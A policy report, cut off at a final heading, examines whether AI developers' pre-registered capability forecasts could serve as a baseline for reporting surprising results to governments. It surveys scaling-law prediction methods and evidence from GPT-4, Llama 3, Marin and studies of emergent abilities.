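# AI developers' own capability forecasts as a baseline for surprise

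## The proposal and the terms it uses

A *capability forecast* is a developer's prediction of what a large AI model will be able to do, made from information available before the training run. These forecasts vary in accuracy. Under one AI governance proposal, the developer would file its forecast in advance, and testers would measure what the finished model can do. If the model did much better than forecast, the developer would have to tell someone outside the company, most likely a government.

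Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will complete 40% of a fixed set of hacking exercises, and has agreed with the government on a margin of ten percentage points. A score of 47% requires no report. A score of 65% does, even if the developer's own safety policy treats 65% as harmless. If the developer had predicted 90% and the model scored 90%, it would have nothing to report, however worrying that score might be. The forecast is the *baseline*, the expectation against which people compare a result. A *surprise* is a result that exceeds the baseline by more than a margin set in advance (how wide to make the margin is a separate statistical question). A *registered forecast* is one fixed in a dated record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The duty to report is an *external trigger*, a rule that requires a developer or state to notify someone outside when a defined event occurs.

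The worry goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which described an "unexpected capabilities problem". A new model may have dangerous abilities that its makers neither predicted nor noticed. The 24 authors, some of them staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wanted regulators to be able to see into AI development as it happened. They also recommended risk assessments before training, a practice they called nascent.

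### How developers train and test a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, software shows the model examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so developers need to forecast them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of model development. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, the developer refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. According to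 the report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. A forecast based only on the size of the pre-training run therefore leaves out much of what drove recent progress.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, and compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers have to plan for chips on that scale well ahead, so compute is one of the more predictable inputs to any forecast.

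During the run the developer tracks the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next fragment of a text. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that actually follows, its loss on that fragment is −log *p*. This is about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and zero when *p* is one. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula relating training compute, data or model size to performance, most often to loss. The developer can train a few small models with little compute, fit the formula to their results and use it to predict the large model's performance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

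Outsiders want to know whether a model can break into a power company's network or help someone make a pathogen, and a loss figure does not settle that. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), loss declines smoothly, but an ability can appear abruptly. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" only for abilities that appear without warning during training and that even someone who knew every detail of the setup would struggle to predict. If most dangerous abilities are emergent in this sense, developers are guessing about them just as outsiders are.

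*Benchmarks* are standardised tests that measure a model's abilities on a fixed set of tasks. The score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's account of elicitation, which includes training the model further on the ability in question, improving the prompts, having several agents work together, and connecting whatever tools and plugins help most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that safety policies usually call for tests designed to elicit the model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

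A forecast is hard to use as a baseline unless it specifies the elicitation it assumes. Suppose the developer predicted 40% on the hacking exercises with ordinary prompts, and an outside tester reaches 65% after a month of building tools for the model. If the forecast didn't specify the elicitation, nobody can say whether it was wrong or the tester just worked harder. Changes in post-training raise a related problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already reachable behaviours more reliable from training that brings previously unreachable ones within reach, and argues that you cannot tell from the name of the method which has happened. A developer that improves its post-training halfway through a project may be doing either, and its original forecast may not cover either kind of change.

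The last term is the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define such thresholds in their safety frameworks. A threshold is a fixed level of danger, whereas a baseline changes with every new forecast. A model can surprise its developers while still far below a threshold, or cross one when they forecast it would.

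### Why use the developer's forecast?

Whether a capability is unexpected depends on whose forecast is the baseline. The developer knows the planned compute, the data, the training methods and how the small trial models performed. A government could instead take its baseline from independent experts or from the trend in published benchmark scores, but these forecasts are made without knowing what is going into the training run. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described a "large information asymmetry" between those who develop frontier AI and those who oversee or use it.

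Disclosures since then have not filled this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they publish, found that only IBM and Writer, out of 14 companies, disclosed the compute used for their final training run. The developers whose models are thought to use the most compute were the most secretive about it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that many companies also do not disclose model size and architecture.

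This secrecy makes an outsider's surprise ambiguous. When a model beats the public's expectations, it may have done better than its inputs implied, or the public may not have known how large the training run was. Only the first explanation suggests that the developer no longer understands what it is building. Measuring surprise against the developer's own forecast rules out the second, because the developer knew the size of the run. This is the best reason to prefer the developer's forecast, but it holds only to the extent that the forecast reflects what the developer believed.

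Governments can also use training compute as a trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations present systemic risk, and a US executive order, 14110, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment, so compute serves as a proxy. A government can use a compute threshold to learn of a large training run in advance, but not to judge whether the resulting model is what its developer expected.

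*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends another option, mandatory reporting whenever a model shows any of a list of pre-specified capabilities, with the reporting threshold set below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. This is simpler than a forecast-based trigger, and it catches dangerous models even when their capabilities were forecast. But somebody has to decide beforehand which score on which test is worth reporting, and the same paper notes that existing thresholds are not always well defined. A forecast-based trigger also needs a test, but it doesn't require agreement on what score is dangerous.

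### Belfield's proposal and a stricter relative

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, January 2025) is a short paper that makes the clearest case for developers to share forecasts before training. It builds on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", as appropriate. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did so, and to disclose more detail to trusted actors, such as home governments, where publication would be too risky or too commercially sensitive. Belfield proposes that, before a run begins, companies share its expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the security measures, and the names of the teams that will test the model. They would also share the expected capability level and whether they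 think the model will approach any risk threshold.

Belfield claims three benefits. The first is shared awareness and preparedness. Governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, so they reacted late and perhaps overreacted. With notice, outside testers can have staff ready when training ends, and governments can prepare cyber defences, the police, schools and retraining services. The second is better risk assessment and management. A government that knows the expected capability level can compare it with the planned compute and data, and can help protect the project from espionage or sabotage during training. The third is predictability and accountability. When companies state their expectations clearly, society can anticipate new models more easily, and outsiders can later hold the companies to what they said.

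Only accountability requires anyone to go back to the forecast afterwards. A forecast that turned out somewhat wrong could still serve preparedness, as long as it gave fair warning. An alarm demands more of the forecast, because the size of the error is the signal. Belfield does not propose an alarm. Belfield accepts that scaling laws are not an exact science and that surprises can happen, and to deal with these proposes that companies explain beforehand how they will monitor the model during training.

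Belfield thinks disclosure would be little burden, since companies "will already hold all of the information". That is hard to dispute for dates and compute, but the argument is weaker for capability levels. Belfield reasons that companies *should* have such predictions in order to keep their other Seoul commitments, which does not show that they do. A company may know exactly when a training run will end but have only a hunch about what the resulting model will be able to do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 described predicting a new model's capabilities as "a fun guessing game".

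*Certified Safe* (2024), published some months earlier, proposes a stricter design. It borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft, and would forbid any training run above 10²⁶ operations without a regulator's approval. To get approval, the developer files concrete predictions of the model's performance, for example on benchmarks, at several *checkpoints* (saved intermediate versions of the model). Each prediction comes with a tolerance range and supporting arguments, and the regulator approves the run only if it finds the arguments reasonable.

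Then training starts and the developer tests each checkpoint. If a result falls outside its predicted range, the developer must revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions point to a much more capable model than it first described, security must increase. In an extreme case the regulator can halt the run, for instance when a model already matches the state of the art a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve substantially. This scheme is the closest in the literature to a full surprise-based regime, and it requires far more of a government than the simple proposal does. The regulator in *Certified Safe* has the architecture, the data and the training plan before training starts, whereas under the simple proposal the government might have only a forecast and might first learn of a problem from the developer's report.

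### The argument in five premises

For a developer's forecast to work as the baseline for an external trigger, five things have to be true.

1. *The capabilities that matter can be forecast.* This fails if dangerous abilities tend to appear abruptly, or come from later improvements in post-training that nobody could have allowed for.
2. *Developers record such forecasts in advance.* If companies predict only loss and general benchmark scores, or leave their views on dangerous abilities as talk in a meeting, there is no baseline to exceed.
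3. *Exceeding the forecast is what outsiders need to know about.* The premise is false if the most dangerous models perform just as their makers expected, or if most surprises turn out to be harmless.
4. *Outsiders can check both the forecast and the result.* They cannot do so if the developer alone keeps the record and runs the tests, or if it keeps the model in-house, where regulators, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns, cannot independently establish that it exists.
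5. *Developers have no strong reason to distort the forecast.* A company that can avoid ever having to report, at little cost, by filing a *loose forecast*, one set so high or so wide that hardly any result would exceed it, has such a reason.

The premises partly depend on one another. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators might earn some confidence in their capability forecasts through a good track record, but that no such track record existed. Building one requires recorded forecasts, so the first premise is hard to test until the second is met. The need for honesty also depends on how well a government can check the forecasts. If it sees only the final number, it has to trust the developer's motives almost entirely, but it could rely on them less if it were able to inspect the small-scale results behind a forecast and spot a padded one.

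## How developers predict a model's performance before training ends

Some developers predict a large model's scores from the scores of smaller models, and a few have published their predictions next to the results. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model is weak by current standards, but section 3 of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction method clearly enough to follow step by step, and later researchers have borrowed from that method.

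A developer can train a small model many times and adjust the settings until it works well, but a run of GPT-4's size costs too much for that. OpenAI therefore built training software that would behave predictably at every scale, and it tested its predictions against the final run to gain confidence in the training. This gives some support to Belfield's assumption that companies already have forecasts, if only for their own use.

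### GPT-4's loss

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same methods as GPT-4, none with more than 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured each model's loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the term aC^b shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the *irreducible loss*, the part that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will type next. Fitting the formula means choosing the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the small models' results.

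In an invented example, a = 0.3, b = −0.1, c = 1, and compute is measured as a fraction of the full run's. A model trained with 1/10,000 of the full compute has a loss of about 1.75, one with 1/100 has about 1.48, and the full model has 1.30. Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss, but by less than the one before.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using only results from smaller models. The final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI withheld the actual compute figure, so its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures, which also makes it the easiest to predict.

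### GPT-4's coding ability

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. The *pass rate* on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. For this the formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E stands for the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. To get the left-hand side, take the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, average the logarithms and drop the minus sign. The result is zero for a model that solves every problem on every attempt, and it rises as the model fails more often. According to the formula it falls smoothly as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve on models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

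Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives a different answer from averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the *geometric mean*, which is only 30% because the hard problem lowers it more. A problem the model never solves would make the geometric mean zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

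OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six buckets by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. It published a chart for the third-easiest bucket and called that prediction very accurate. It said the predictions for the other five did almost as well, the main exception being that GPT-4 scored worse than predicted on the easiest bucket. OpenAI gave no error figures for any bucket, so a reader can't calculate how wide a margin would have covered the misses.

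The miss on the easiest problems would not have counted as a surprise in the sense used here, because the model fell short of the forecast. The exclusion of the hardest problems is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to base a warning system on this method. Developers have no data to fit for an ability that small models lack altogether, and outsiders most want warning of that sort of ability. The published forecasts also didn't cover GPT-4's headline HumanEval score of 67.0%, which was an ordinary pass rate on the benchmark, whereas OpenAI had predicted a mean of logarithms for selected groups of problems.

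OpenAI wrote that it registered the coding predictions before training was complete, using only information available before training. It didn't say that it registered them before training began. It also didn't say where it kept the record or who else could see it, so outsiders have to trust the company about the date. This falls short of a registered forecast but is much better than a prediction first announced with the result.

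OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict some capabilities. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy on this task had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low, which is the kind of error a surprise-based alarm is meant to catch.

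### How far a small error travels

This example of the coding formula again uses invented values, α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, with the full run's compute as 1. At 1/1,000 of that compute, C^(−k) is 1,000^0.2, or about 3.98. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 1.99, so the typical (geometric mean) pass rate is e^(−1.99), or about 14%. At full compute, C^(−k) is 1, the formula gives 0.5, and the pass rate is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A developer who had seen pass rates no higher than 14% would therefore forecast 61% for the full run.

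If the developer has the slope, k, slightly wrong but the curve still passes through the measured 14% point, the forecast for the full model drops to 56% when k is 0.18 and rises to 65% when k is 0.22. A 10% error in k therefore moves the forecast by four or five percentage points. The same error matters more when the developer extrapolates further. If the largest small model had used only 1/10,000 of the compute, the two forecasts would be 55% and 66%.

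A ten-point margin, like the one in the earlier hacking example, would cover errors of this size but not the error from a much worse fit. If a developer estimated k at 0.15 when the true value was 0.2, they would forecast 49% and the finished model would score 61%. That 12-point gap would set off the alarm only because the developer's estimate of k was wrong, even though training had gone exactly as the true curve implied.

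In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a law modelled on OpenAI's, with an extra constant for error that compute does not remove. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). They tested the law by *backtesting*, which means using earlier data to predict a result that is already known. They fitted the law to models trained with less compute and to unfinished versions of models, predicted how the model trained with the most compute would do on grade-school mathematics problems, and compared the prediction with its actual score.

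For a single attempt at each problem, or for at least one success in a hundred attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For at least one success in ten thousand attempts, the fit needed a model within about a factor of 30. Even within the reliable range, the single-attempt forecasts missed the logarithm of the pass rate by about 10%. If the true pass rate were 61%, the forecast would be between 58% and 64%.

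OpenAI had extrapolated its coding forecast across at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute, much further than Schaeffer and colleagues found reliable. The two results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI sorted its problems by difficulty, left out the hardest ones and controlled the training of every model in the fit, any of which could have helped. But another developer, using another benchmark, may not be able to forecast as far ahead as OpenAI reported. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting performance from the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. The constants in that formula stayed stable even when they fitted it on models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute.

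### Meta, Marin and the two-step method

Meta used a different method for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that ordinary scaling laws predict only the loss and that fits based on small runs can be noisy. Meta therefore predicted benchmark accuracy in two steps.

Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and measured the negative logarithm of the probability each one gave to the correct answers on a benchmark, adjusted so that answers could be compared. It fitted a straight-line relation between this figure and training compute, and used it to predict the figure for the full model, which would use 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the figure into accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays near the level of guessing while the model is weak, climbs quickly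 once the model starts to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and flattens near 100%.

Meta published the result for ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The forecast extrapolated over a factor of about 3,800 in compute and slightly underestimated the final model's performance. Meta called it quite accurate. But ARC Challenge was an easy test of the method. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a poor estimate of the probabilities gives roughly the right accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for tasks models are only beginning to manage.

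The small models were also too weak to show the upper part of the curve. Meta filled it in with results from its older Llama 2 models, which it had trained on a different mix of data and with a different way of splitting text into fragments. A developer at the frontier may find that no existing model can do the task well, and then it has to guess this part of the curve.

Another of Meta's experiments shows that predicting a large model's improvement from a small model's can produce too high a forecast. Late in pre-training, Meta trained models further on the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, while the 405-billion-parameter model's gains were negligible.

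Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, used a similar two-step method on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their predictions missed by an average of 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. These averages are useful for setting a margin because they cover several tasks, though the errors on some tasks were larger.

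It isn't settled whether predicting an intermediate measure from compute, and then the final score from that measure, works better than predicting the score directly. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), researchers at Apple point out that the two-step method depends on a close relation between the intermediate measure and the final score, and that errors from a badly chosen measure carry over into the forecast. They found that predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better. Two competent developers could therefore make different forecasts in good faith from the same small models.

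The most open forecasts come from Marin, a project that trains models in public. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run, and came within 0.2%. It also forecasts scores for coding, mathematics and general knowledge in two steps. It first fits a scaling law to the probability of the right answer, because this improves smoothly even below about 10²¹ operations, where accuracy stays near chance. It then converts the probabilities into scores using a pool of other people's models, so it depends on existing models, as Meta does.

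Marin repeated the exercise with a model of 129 billion parameters. The computer scientist Percy Liang reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 before launch. The finished model's loss was lower, which is better, so the result exceeded the baseline. That wouldn't justify notifying a government, which is a good reason to require a margin above the baseline. Marin shows that a developer can publish a dated forecast before a run and let the public compare it with the result. However, its runs are about a thousand times smaller than the largest ones of 2025, and it has no trade secrets to protect.

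A developer can also update its forecast during training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model, using only the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. Measures tailored to each task, based on how the model handles expert solutions, predicted accuracy better than either loss or compute did. Such a forecast is closer to the checkpoint predictions in *Certified Safe* than to one recorded before training. It may well be more accurate, but a developer that substitutes it for the original forecast also changes the baseline for measuring surprise.

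### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts concern pre-training, which accounted for most of a model's capability in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning, so a good prediction of the pre-trained model's performance was also a fairly good prediction of the released model's.

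That has changed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. They describe the methods for scaling it up as still "more art than science". Their own study, by researchers at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and proposed this law:

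R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of the training set. They fitted the curve to the results from the first 50,000 hours and extended it over the rest, and the later results followed it closely. This is a real but modest success for this report's purposes, because the forecast only covered a doubling of GPU-hours, in a run that was already half finished, on problems of the same kind as those in the training set. Someone forecasting before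 the run would not have had the results from the first 50,000 hours.

A forecast of this kind applies only to one particular training recipe, because technical details can change the result. In the study, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with more, and some became unstable in longer runs.

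The shape of the curve is also disputed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped law with one in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed training well, but their forecasts diverge at higher compute because only the S-shaped curve levels off.

An invented case shows how far forecasts from two formulas can differ. Let R₀ be 20%, A be 60%, B be 1 and C_mid be 10,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped law gives pass rates of 30% at about 3,300 hours, 40% at 10,000 and 50% at 30,000. A straight line that adds ten points with each tripling of compute passes through the same three values. At 90,000 hours, the S-shaped law gives 56% and the straight line 60%. At 270,000, they give 59% and 70%. A developer with data only up to 30,000 hours could defend either forecast. If the model then scored 70% at 270,000 hours, it would beat the S-shaped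 forecast by 11 points but match the straight-line one, so the choice of formula would determine whether anyone outside the developer heard about the result.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also finds that researchers cannot estimate the ceiling reliably without very long runs, since most runs stop before the curve flattens. In the smallest models, however, which had 20 million parameters, the ceiling was predictable from the pre-training loss. If that held for large models, a developer could forecast the post-trained model's performance before training began by predicting the loss from compute, then the ceiling from the loss. So far, the evidence that the loss predicts the ceiling comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use.

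Companies have been sounding more confident that gains from reinforcement learning are predictable. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning, meaning the gains follow a straight line when one axis is logarithmic. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta as promising "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning for its Muse Spark model. The model is the first step on a "scaling ladder", where each generation is supposed to validate the last before Meta builds a bigger one. Meta also claimed to have matched its previous model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. After an improvement like that, the developer can't use the old scaling law as it stands and has to fit a new one for the new methods.

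These statements describe how steadily performance rises, but an outsider can't score them as forecasts without a number and a date. The Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* describes a more modest use for the fits. Researchers use early measurements to predict the last part of a training run, mainly so that they can compare design choices without completing every run.

### What became of OpenAI's pledge

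After describing the GPT-4 predictions, OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The plan would have fixed two weaknesses of the GPT-4 exercise by covering more than loss and coding and by making the predictions before training started. OpenAI did not promise to publish the predictions or deposit them with a third party.

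OpenAI's recent documents mostly describe what finished models can do. The launch post for *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. When scores are this close to the maximum, a result can't exceed a high forecast by much. If a developer had predicted 95% on ExploitBench, the result could have beaten the forecast by at most five points, so an alarm set at ten points above the forecast could never have gone off.

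A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating how OpenAI's staff use the model for coding. This method forecasts how a trained model will behave once people start using it, so it comes too late to serve as a baseline for the training run. It also concerns the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities.

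OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, describes the evaluations OpenAI used to judge whether the models had reached its High or Critical thresholds in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Readers can't tell from these whether OpenAI expected the results. The card also covers an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz shows in a review (Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The index is named after a scale by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. A developer could forecast such a number before each training run more easily than dozens of separate scores, but a jump in one dangerous skill might barely change it.

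None of this shows whether OpenAI has kept its pledge, since the company could have registered predictions privately for every model since GPT-4. The difference hardly matters for an external trigger, because a government cannot tell that a model has beaten a forecast that nobody outside the company knows about.

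## Why dangerous capabilities are harder to predict than loss

A developer registering a forecast of its next model's hacking ability would have a harder job than OpenAI had in predicting GPT-4's loss. It would have to predict the loss, estimate what hacking-test score goes with that loss, and then judge what a model with that score could do to a real company's network. Each step adds error. It would also have to account for gains from reinforcement learning, better tools and extra computing power after pre-training.

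### From loss to a test score

Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities. Earlier research found that this rule holds across different model sizes and designs, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The rule is less reliable in general, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites models with nearly identical loss that performed quite differently on tests. A developer that changes its training data between generations therefore can't assume that the old relationship between loss and test scores still applies.

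The way tests are scored also makes capabilities harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. They first used the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, the science test Meta also used, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect relationship. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the probability on the listed answers, rescaled to add up to 100%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

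Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives 40% to the right one. It answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly, at 20% each, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one wrong option. A developer could therefore predict the 40% perfectly and still not know whether the model will answer correctly. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably cancel out the resulting forecast errors.

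Hacking and coding tests usually require the model to produce something that works, not choose from listed options. The 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues backtested forecasts on mathematics problems that also required open-ended answers. The forecast depended heavily on how many attempts the model got. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levelled off at a pass rate of about 14%, however much compute the developer used. With a hundred or more attempts, the curve had no such ceiling. Other developers' models had far exceeded 14% on their first attempts well before the study came out, so the curve was a poor predictor for models outside the one family it was fitted to.

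In the same study, a formula that treated model size and the amount of data separately fitted the existing results more closely than the compute formula did, but it was hardly better at predicting the most expensive model's performance. For a regulator inspecting a developer's curves, a close fit to the small models' scores is therefore weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

### How often the scaling laws hold

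In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Performance improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on who ran the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models followed a clean scaling law and another's did not, although both groups had used some of the same training text.

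*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, reached a more hopeful conclusion a few months later. The researchers ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted scores on twelve popular benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on grade-school mathematics.

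These results conflict less than they seem to. Apple kept the data and training recipe fixed, extrapolated less than sevenfold, and excluded results less than five points above chance from the fit. When it trained models on general web text alone, their coding and mathematics scores stayed near chance, leaving no trend to fit. Scaling laws for benchmarks seem to work well once an ability has appeared, provided the training recipe stays the same.

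### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers have disputed for years whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from the way people measure them. If a model improves from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000, a tester who tries each problem once will probably record zero both times. The next model may seem to gain the ability suddenly. If all jumps were like this, developers could forecast them by measuring more finely.

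In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. For each problem, they sampled answers until one or two were correct, up to a limit of about 100,000, and divided the successes by the attempts. Before training the largest model in the first series, they used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict its score on the HumanEval coding test. They predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%.

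Their other predictions were less exact. On a task where the model names a film from a string of emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. The method needs an automatic way to check answers, which makes it practical for short coding problems but very expensive for a hacking exercise that takes hours.

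Finer measurement didn't remove every jump. On five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns, performance accelerated faster than the scaling law predicted. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a problem, and that a mechanism useless in small models can outperform the others in large ones.

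A forecast can fail if larger models switch to a different mechanism for solving a task. In an invented example, a model has two mechanisms and uses whichever gives the higher pass rate. Each mechanism's pass rate is e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. The first mechanism has c = 4 and α = 0.1, and the second has c = 16 and α = 0.5. At sizes 1 and 10, the first mechanism does better, with pass rates of 2% and 4%. A developer who fits those results will forecast 8% at size 100 and 13% at size 1,000. But models of those sizes use the second mechanism, and their actual pass rates are 20% and 60%. The developer could not have detected the error from the small models' scores, because those models used only the first mechanism.

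Chance also affects what a model can do, because developers fill it with random starting values before training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten sets of starting values at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It finds that some abilities appear abruptly when the model learns which parts of a text to attend to. It also cites work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on their starting values. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

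If large models behave the same way, a single predicted score is the wrong kind of forecast for such abilities. Suppose 30% of runs would produce a model that scores 90%, and the rest would produce one that scores 5%. The average score is about 30%, which no run would produce. With that average as the baseline and a ten-point margin, 30% of runs would set off the alarm by chance. The developer would do better to forecast a 30% chance of the high score, but then one good result wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

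### From a test score to ability in the world

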